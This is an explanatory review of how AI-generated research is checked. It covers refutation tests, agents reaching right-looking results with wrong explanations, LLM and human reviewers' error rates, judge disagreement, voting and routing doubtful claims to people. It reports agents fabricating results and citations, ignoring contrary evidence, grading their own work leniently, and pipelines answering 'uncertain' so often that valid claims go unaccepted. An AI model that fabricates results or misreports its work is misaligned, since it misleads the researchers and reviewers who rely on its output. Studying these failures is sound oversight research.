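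Fa and Culjak propose that agents instead look for ways a claim could fail. An invented survey illustrates how such a test works. It records how many of 2,000 people have symptoms of depression.

| Group | Symptoms with high vitamin D | Symptoms with low vitamin D |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 70 of 1,000 (7%) | 130 of 1,000 (13%) |
| Physically active people | 40 of 800 (5%) | 10 of 200 (5%) |
| Inactive people | 30 of 200 (15%) | 120 of 800 (15%) |

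The original analysis uses only the top row. Symptoms are nearly twice as common among people with low vitamin D, and the p-value is far below 0.001. But people who exercise outdoors get more sunlight, which raises vitamin D, and exercise may protect against depression. If vitamin D itself protects against depression, the difference should remain among equally active people. It disappears in both activity groups, so activity accounts for the whole correlation.

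A second survey of a similar population would probably find 7 and 13 per cent again, so replication alone would not expose the mistake. Reanalysis would not expose it either if the survey had not asked about exercise. Researchers would have to give vitamin D to people chosen at random and compare them with the rest.

Fa and Culjak propose treating a result as incomplete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Journals would require an analysis that others can run, and reviewers would use agents to try to refute the main claim. Lack of time used to be a reasonable excuse for skipping such checks, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can produce attempts to refute it just as easily.

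An agent might choose easy tests, but passing a test is good evidence only if a false claim would probably have failed it, as in the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule. Running many tests also makes it more likely that one gives a striking result by chance. Fa and Culjak cite POPPER, a 2025 system that deals with this problem by converting each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence whose average is at most 1 when there is no effect.

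E-values from successive tests can be multiplied. If there is no effect, the running product has at most a 5 per cent chance of ever reaching 20, however many tests the system runs. Three tests with e-values of 4, 0.5 and 12 give a product of 24, which is enough to reject the hypothesis of no effect at the 5 per cent level. POPPER performed about as well as PhD-level bioinformaticians in much less time. But its tests only use existing databases, so it can't run the experiment that would separate a cause from a correlation.

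### Right results with wrong explanations

A real pattern can come with a false explanation. In *Position*, Eulig (2026) calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" and looks for it in 28 runs of AI coding agents.

Using a simulation of a light detector in ice, the agents had to work out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish passing muons from electrons. One measure that works is the share of photons arriving within about a nanosecond of the first one, which is higher for muons. Claude Opus 4.6 did 20 of the runs, with four different sets of instructions.

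| Instructions | Runs | Right-looking result with a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| An open question | 5 | 3 |
| Fixed distances and a five-step procedure | 5 | 0 |
| The correct measure supplied | 5 | 0 |
| Background information that was partly false | 5 | 1 |

Two Gemini 2.5 models carried out the other eight runs, and three of those runs had the same fault. The abstract of *Position* on the ICML conference website gives the number as four. The full paper counts the fourth run as an ordinary failure, because the result did not hold even on the agent's own data. The agent had reported almost perfect separation of the particles at 10 metres, but the recalculated score was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

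In the three faulty runs with an open question, the agents measured the share of photons that arrived in the first 20 to 25 per cent of each event's own time range. At 10 metres, the average was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons. The agents concluded that electrons produce a sharper burst of early light. At 25 metres, both averages were 0.51.

The difference at 10 metres came from the number of photons. Electron events there had about eight times as many as muon events, so they were more likely to include a rare late one. If almost all the photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds, the first quarter of that range is 2.5 nanoseconds long and misses many of them. If one more photon arrives at 60 nanoseconds, the first quarter grows to 15 nanoseconds and contains almost all of them. When Eulig used a fixed window of one nanosecond on the same events, the order reversed, with 0.37 for muons and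 0.17 for electrons.

An agent can reject a false claim it was given and still make a mistake of its own. Five agents received partly false background information, which said that electrons have the higher early share, and all five rejected this after looking at the data. One of them then chose the spread of arrival times as its measure and claimed, as justification, that geometry alone spreads muon light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds, although its own table gave a spread of 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres.

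Eulig proposes a simple test for such explanations. A checker turns the explanation into a prediction for a setting the agent did not use to support it, gets data for that setting, and sends the claim to a person if the prediction fails. The test flagged four of the seven faulty runs. It missed the three agents with the misleading time window because they had carefully limited where their measure applied. Exposing them took a recalculation with a measure already known to work, which researchers studying something new would not have.

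Eulig classified the runs without a second reviewer and designed both checks afterwards, so their catching all seven is weak evidence of how many faults they would catch elsewhere. A wrong explanation can also pass if it predicts correctly at every setting tried. The sample is too small to show how common the problem is, and the models are now several generations old. A remedy that works for one model may also not work for another. The five-step procedure told agents to ask what could be wrong. None of the five Claude runs that used it were faulty, but both Gemini runs were.

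### How far slow tests limit automation

Bisht and colleagues argue that agents cannot yet do natural science on their own, partly because physical tests are slow and hard to interpret. A proof assistant accepts a proof or reports an error within seconds. In materials research, calculating a compound's stability takes hours and gives only a rough guide, and trying to make the compound can take months.

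In the search for solid materials that conduct ions in batteries, electrical measurements of a sample combine the effects of the material itself, the boundaries between its grains and its contacts with the electrodes. Separating these effects takes experience that researchers rarely write down, so a model cannot learn it from published papers.

The delay matters most when each attempt depends on the last. An agent that needs 100 attempts will finish in under two hours if each test takes a minute, but in almost 17 years if each takes two months. A laboratory can run tests in parallel, but then it cannot use the result of one to plan the next. It may also waste tests on similar ideas. When Bisht and colleagues asked AI models to suggest hypotheses that would extend published materials papers, ten suggestions from one model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten from ten different models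 to only 3.6.

Faster tests help only if the agent learns from them. Bisht and colleagues cite a study of more than 25,000 agent runs across eight scientific fields, in which agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of runs and revised their conclusions after contrary evidence in only 26 per cent.

Researchers in fields with fast tests reply that autonomy depends on the test available, and Bisht and colleagues accept this for mathematics. Ding and colleagues give examples from other fields. FunSearch keeps a program written by a language model only if it passes an automatic evaluator, and has made new mathematical discoveries this way. Chip designers can run a proposed circuit in a simulator, and engineers can check the exact dimensions of a mechanical part in design software.

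Simulators could bring some of this speed to natural science, and Bisht and colleagues recommend training AI scientists on them. But a simulator tests a finding only against the effects its developers included. If a battery simulation leaves out the resistance between grains, a material that does well in every simulated test can still perform badly in the laboratory.

Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues surveyed, nine ran a closed loop, in which test results guide the next attempt. Only one of the nine, a 2020 materials system called CAMEO, validated its loop with physical experiments, and it did not use a language model. The survey concentrates on computational research, so it is weak evidence of how many laboratories run closed loops with physical experiments.

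Fa and Culjak expect automated laboratories to close the gap. They cite a 2025 project in which GPT-5 directed experiments in one to lower the cost and raise the yield of making proteins outside living cells. That project had measurable targets from the start. In the search for a battery material, people still have to decide how much conductivity, stability and ease of manufacture each matter before they can judge a candidate.

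## How reliable language models and people are as checkers

Most of the checks described so far require a language model or a person to decide whether a claim is acceptable. That checker can accept a bad claim (a false pass) or reject a good one (a false alarm). A useful test measures both errors, because a checker that rejects everything has no false passes but also rejects every good claim.

Some models report errors in almost every paper they check. *Do Large Language Models know which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026) describes a test in which three open models read articles from eight MDPI journals and answered whether each contained "clear errors". Gemma 3 27B answered yes for almost every article, and GPT-OSS 120B did so for over 90 per cent of the articles in six journals. Some of these answers were probably right, because published papers contain many mistakes. But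 the answers depended far more on the model than on the journal, so they are weak evidence about the articles.

Agents also raise false alarms when they vet data. In *DISCERN* (2026), a benchmark based on real public datasets, agents got perfect scores in 61 per cent of evaluations on checking data integrity and 34 per cent of those on verifying an analysis. They lost points partly for rejecting sound data.

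Reducing missed errors often increases false alarms, and vice versa. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) measured both for language models checking legal citations, some of which the researchers had corrupted. The models caught nearly all citations to the wrong case. When a citation named the right case but pointed to the wrong passage, they caught only 37 to 61 per cent of the hardest examples from court opinions. They often missed these errors because they accepted any passage on the same topic. When instructed to stick more closely to the cited page, the models caught more errors but also raised more false alarms.

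### Finding errors in whole papers

*When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (Son, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced SPOT, an early test made up of 83 published papers with 91 serious errors. The papers' own authors had acknowledged every error, and 59 led to corrections and 32 to retractions. Ten models read the text and figures of each paper and listed the errors they found. OpenAI's o3 found the most, 21.1 per cent of the known errors, and no other model found more than about 10 per cent. Only about one in 16 of the errors o3 reported matched a known error.

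Those models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the figures are out of date. Three studies from 2026 used newer models, though not the newest.

- Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, went back to part of SPOT, the 29 errors in equations and proofs from its mathematics and computer science papers. Their tool, PAT, divides a paper into segments, spends more computing on the harder ones and merges the resulting reports.
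- Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers by changing or deleting text, then ran the papers through eleven systems.
- Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors, from subtle to blatant, in 30 recent preprints. They also had the twelve reviewing systems read an unaltered copy of each paper, to measure false alarms. One of the twelve was their own system, Skepthical, which retrieves cited papers and checks algebra and arithmetic with software.

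| Study | Errors to find | Found by the best system (%) | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 real errors in ten fields | 21.1 (o3) | 94% of reports matched no known error |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 real errors in equations and proofs | 89.7 (PAT) | No rate reported |
| Litvak | 100 planted errors in psychology | 71 (GPT-5.5) | Not measured |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted errors in astrophysics | 70.6 (Skepthical) | Below 10% for most systems |
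| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted errors in machine learning | 81.1 (GPT-5.5) | Below 10% for most systems |

The first two rows make progress look faster than it was. Google's paper puts o3's 21.1 per cent beside PAT's result, but that figure covers all of SPOT, including duplicated images, which o3 never detected. On equations and proofs, o3 had already found 62.6 per cent of the errors in at least one of four attempts. Google's grading was also more lenient, because it accepted any description logically equivalent to the known error. The fairest comparison for PAT is with a single call to Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it uses, which found 55.2 per cent.

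All of the papers in Google's test contained a serious error, so the test could not measure how often PAT flags a correct proof as wrong. The best evidence on this comes from authors who tried an earlier version before submitting to two computer science conferences. Only 56 per cent of respondents at STOC and 65 per cent at ICML rated its comments as mostly or entirely factual, and one of the most common complaints was that it called correct proofs incorrect. But 12 per cent at STOC and 35 per cent at ICML said it had found a theoretical error that took more than an hour to fix.

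Instructions can matter as much as the choice of model. Zubeldia and colleagues tested three models with a one-sentence request for a referee report and, separately, with 978 lines of instructions. On astrophysics papers, Gemini 3.1 Pro found 12 per cent of the errors with the short request and 37 per cent with the long instructions. GPT-5.5 found about 61 per cent with either. Tools helped when a model could use them to test a claim. With the long instructions, Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 per cent of the numerical errors by reading alone and 91 per cent when it could also run code.

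Skepthical caught 47 per cent of citation errors in astrophysics papers, against 27 per cent for the next best system, because it was required to retrieve the cited papers. It had no lead on machine-learning papers, perhaps because the models had already been trained on that literature.

The low false-alarm rates could also be misleading, because a language model set aside any criticisms that were vague or open to interpretation before anyone judged the rest of the criticisms of the unaltered papers. An author who receives the full review still has to deal with the ones that were set aside.

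All eleven systems missed the same seven of Litvak's errors, all of them deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's preregistration and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. A careful reviewer would ask about both, because their absence leaves room for selective reporting. Machine-written papers have the same kind of gap when a pipeline leaves out its less successful runs.

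### The same papers under a second judge

GPT-6 Astra was both the official judge and the top-scoring agent in the benchmark by Lee and colleagues. To test how much the results depended on the judge, Alfaqeeh and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the 135 submissions. Claude ran in different software from the official judge but used the same instructions, rubric and scoring code.

The official judge had passed six of the 30 submissions on integrity, and the second judge passed 12. The second judge passed seven that the official judge had failed and failed one that the official judge had passed. Chance variation explains little of this disagreement, because each judge's repeated gradings agreed on at least 93 per cent of the items, while the two judges agreed with each other on only 81 per cent of the integrity items.

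Small differences in strictness can greatly change the number of passes, because one failed item fails the whole submission. The rubrics have about 18 integrity items each. If the items are independent and a paper has a 95 per cent chance of passing each one, it has about a 40 per cent chance of passing them all. At 98 per cent per item, that chance rises to about 70 per cent. The official rule is also slightly stricter because it counts a tie among the judge's four gradings as a failure. The second judge graded most papers only once.

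Both judges ranked the groups of agents in the same order. OpenAI's agents failed the fewest integrity items (3.5 per cent under the official judge and 1.3 per cent under the second), followed by Anthropic's (16.7 and 8.1) and the open-weight models (27.6 and 23.9). The second judge is from Anthropic, so favouritism by the official judge, GPT-6 Astra, is unlikely to explain OpenAI's whole lead. The second judge's extra leniency was greatest towards Anthropic's own agents, but with 30 submissions this could be chance. The benchmark's rankings deserve more trust than its pass rates, because the judges disagreed on the rates and Alfaqeeh and colleagues did not check by hand which judge was right about the disputed items.

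### Avoiding errors by answering "uncertain"

A checker can also avoid false passes by declining to decide. *Propose, Critique, Falsify* tested this with five models on biomedical claims, synthetic statistical experiments and judgements of novelty. It compared pipelines by false discovery rate, the share of accepted claims that are false.

Suppose a pipeline checks 100 claims, 40 of which are true. If it accepts 20 and two of those are false, its false discovery rate is 10 per cent. If it answers "uncertain" to all 100, it makes no false discoveries but also finds none of the 40 true claims, and its false discovery rate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero.

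When the pipeline included criticism and falsification stages, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o answered "uncertain" so often that they missed many valid claims. GPT-5.4 instead accepted nearly all the claims, and three-quarters of those it accepted were false. A developer who tunes such a pipeline on one model therefore has to test it again after switching to another.

The false discovery rate rose for every model tested when the model refined its own answers. This fits what Lee and colleagues saw in agents' work sessions, where the agents checked their own work leniently.

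### When a vote helps

Developers often try to make judging more reliable by having several judges vote. This works only to the extent that the judges make different mistakes.

Suppose three judges examine 1,000 bad claims, and each judge passes 20 per cent of them. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three pass a given claim is 0.2³, or 0.008, and the chance that exactly two do is 3 × 0.2² × 0.8, or 0.096. A majority vote would therefore pass about 104 of the 1,000 claims.

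| Arrangement | Bad claims passed, of 1,000 | Good claims rejected, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| One judge | 200 | 100 |
| Majority of three, independent errors | 104 | 28 |
| All three must accept, independent errors | 8 | 271 |
| Three judges with identical errors, either rule | 200 | 100 |

Real judges usually fall between these extremes. If 100 of the bad claims fool all three judges and the judges err independently on the rest, each judge still passes 200 bad claims, and the majority passes about 131. Adding more judges of the same kind brings the majority's total closer to 100 but never below it.

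In Litvak's results, the systems missed some of the same errors. The best system caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, and all eleven together caught 93. If they had missed errors independently, they would almost certainly have caught all 100 between them. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors. On SPOT, by contrast, o3 found 18 per cent of the errors in one run and 38 per cent in at least one of four runs. Repetition helped o3 because its results varied so much between runs, while the newer models seem to miss the same errors each time.

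Pooling comments also gives people more to read. Litvak's eleven systems made 3,641 comments on ten papers, many of them presumably duplicates, and nobody checked how many were right. Jayaram and colleagues give the example of a model that raises ten issues each time it reads a paper and has a 10 per cent chance of finding the critical error. A person would have to read about 100 issues to find that error once.

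Agreement between models does not show that they are accurate. In *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026), several models decided which studies belonged in a literature review. Their decisions agreed closely but were often wrong, so there was little to gain from combining them.

Judges can also adopt each other's mistakes. In December 2026, Newsroom America reported that nine AI adjudicators had read reviews written by other AI systems and unanimously recommended accepting a paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. Because the nine verdicts were based on the same reviews, they are much weaker evidence than nine independent verdicts would be. However, a single paper does not show how often this happens, and a conference's rejection does not prove that a paper is bad.

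### Judging merit

Language models have often been too generous when deciding whether a paper deserves publication, which is a different task from finding its errors. Verma and Landrum (2026), in *All Accept, No Reject*, gave 137 manuscripts to six OpenAI models. GPT-5 and o3 accepted about the same share as the human reviewers, roughly 67 per cent, and the other four accepted more than 98 per cent. GPT-5 and o3 may not have chosen the same papers as the human reviewers, though.

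*ReviewerToo* (2025) measured how often a language model and human reviewers agreed with ICLR's decisions on 1,963 submissions. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched the conference's decision in 81.8 per cent of cases, and the average human reviewer in 83.9 per cent. The human figure is partly circular, because the reviewers' opinions helped to determine those decisions.

Models seem to be worse at judging research that nobody has done yet. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Over 92 pairs, the best model matched the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, against an estimated 77 per cent for people. Guessing would give 50 per cent, and with so few pairs chance alone could move a score by about ten points either way. Sarah Wang reran the test in November with three newer models. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance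 on TASTE* (2026) reports that two scored near chance and one below it. The test measures how well models judge a proposal's promise, so a model that does badly on it may still be good at checking whether a number matches a log. The human figure also shows that experts often disagree with one another.

### What people found in 140 machine-written papers

The largest human review described here of machine-written papers covers the output of FARS, the pipeline with the lowest fabrication rate in the comparison by Chen, Zhao and colleagues. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *FARS* that the pipeline's first public run produced 166 papers on AI in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each. The developers kept the weak papers and negative results as well as the successes.

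They then selected 88 volunteers with reviewing experience from 583 applicants to review the papers, and 55 of them submitted 282 valid reviews covering 140 papers. Reviewers had to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw results, looking for eight kinds of failure.

| Failure | Reviews that describe it, of 282 | Of those, reviews that recorded a formal violation |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design, such as an unfair comparison | 64 | 22 |
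| Contradictions within the paper | 37 | 19 |
| Faulty language or reasoning | 31 | 4 |
| Methods or baselines that do not exist in the code | 22 | 20 |
| Fabricated or untraceable results | 21 | 16 |
| Hallucinated citations | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | 7 | 3 |
| False claims of novelty | 5 | 1 |

The counts are approximate because a language model sorted the reviewers' comments into these categories. In all, 47 reviews recorded a formal violation, in 39 of the 140 papers (28 per cent). Chen, Zhao and colleagues had found fabrications in a smaller share of FARS papers, but the reviewers also looked at citations, reasoning and experimental design.

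Most reviewers thought the papers were weak but not dishonest. The average rating was 3.2 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 6 means acceptance. Of the reviews, 93 per cent criticised the experiments, most often for using too few datasets or for not showing that the result would hold elsewhere. Sixteen papers averaged 6, but 14 of those had only one reviewer.

The reviewers often disagreed. Among papers with at least two reviews, the ratings were identical for 28 per cent and at least two levels apart on a six-level scale for 24 per cent. Tang and colleagues point out that human-written papers get similarly mixed reviews. In a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, two independent committees reached different decisions on 23 per cent of the papers.

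Reviewers also differed over integrity. For at least 31 of the 39 papers with a recorded violation, only one reviewer reported it. Some of these papers had only one reviewer, but a paper about language-model efficiency had three, who rated it 6, 6 and 4, and only one of them raised a concern about integrity. Either the other two missed the problem or the one who reported it was mistaken. Tang and colleagues did not plant errors to see how many the reviewers would catch, so the review gives no false-pass rate for people.

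Reviewers reported using a language model in 74 per cent of the reviews, mostly to polish or summarise text, so the human check wasn't fully separate from language models either.

Tang and colleagues also ran an automated reviewer built at Stanford on nearly all the papers. Its average score was 5.0, well above the human average, but it gave only 1.8 per cent of papers a 6 or higher, compared with 11 per cent for human reviewers. Its scores bunched in the middle, so the high average did little to show which papers were good. When Zubeldia and colleagues tested the same tool, it found 41 per cent of the errors planted in astrophysics papers.

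### What human checking costs

Reviewers' time limits human checking more than money does. The FARS reviewers were volunteers, and after a recruitment drive and three weeks of reviewing, 26 of the 166 papers still had no review. If a careful review that includes the code and logs takes four hours, two reviews of every paper would take 1,328 hours, more than three times as long as the system took to produce all 166.

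Checking a dense proof line by line can take a reviewer days, according to Jayaram and colleagues. The best model in Litvak's test cost about 30 cents per paper, and Refine.ink, a commercial reviewing tool, cost about $50. Refine.ink caught fewer errors than the best model but found the most errors that all the others missed.

### Sending the doubtful claims to people

If people can't check everything, a model can settle the clear cases and leave the rest to them. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) proposes a checker that breaks a claim into the smallest conditions that must hold and compares each one with the evidence. The checker then supports the claim, refutes it or abstains.

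Suppose such a checker examines 1,000 claims, of which 900 are sound and 100 are bad.

| Checker's answer | Sound claims | Bad claims | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 700 | 5 | The claim stands |
| Refuted | 10 | 60 | The author corrects or defends it |
| Uncertain | 190 | 35 | A person checks it |

People now have 225 claims to check instead of 1,000. At five minutes each, that takes about 19 hours instead of 83. Five bad claims get through, plus any of the 35 that people miss. "Uncertain" is therefore a useful answer when it is fairly rare and somebody follows it up. If the checker gave it for every claim, as some of the pipelines in *Propose, Critique, Falsify* nearly did, people would again need 83 hours. A developer who reports the two error rates should also report the share of claims the checker left undecided.

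People also need to check a random sample of the claims that the checker accepted, since otherwise nobody would discover its false passes. If a person checks 100 of these claims and finds nothing wrong, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 3 per cent of all accepted claims are bad. This assumes that the person would have recognised a bad claim.

A person who sees the machine's verdict first may agree with it for that reason. To guard against this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues hid the checker's verdict and score from the annotators who labelled numbers by hand. The annotators saw each number in its sentence, along with the three best-matching entries from the agent's files, and could open other files. A laboratory could present its uncertain claims to reviewers in the same way, which would save them from searching for evidence without telling them what to conclude.
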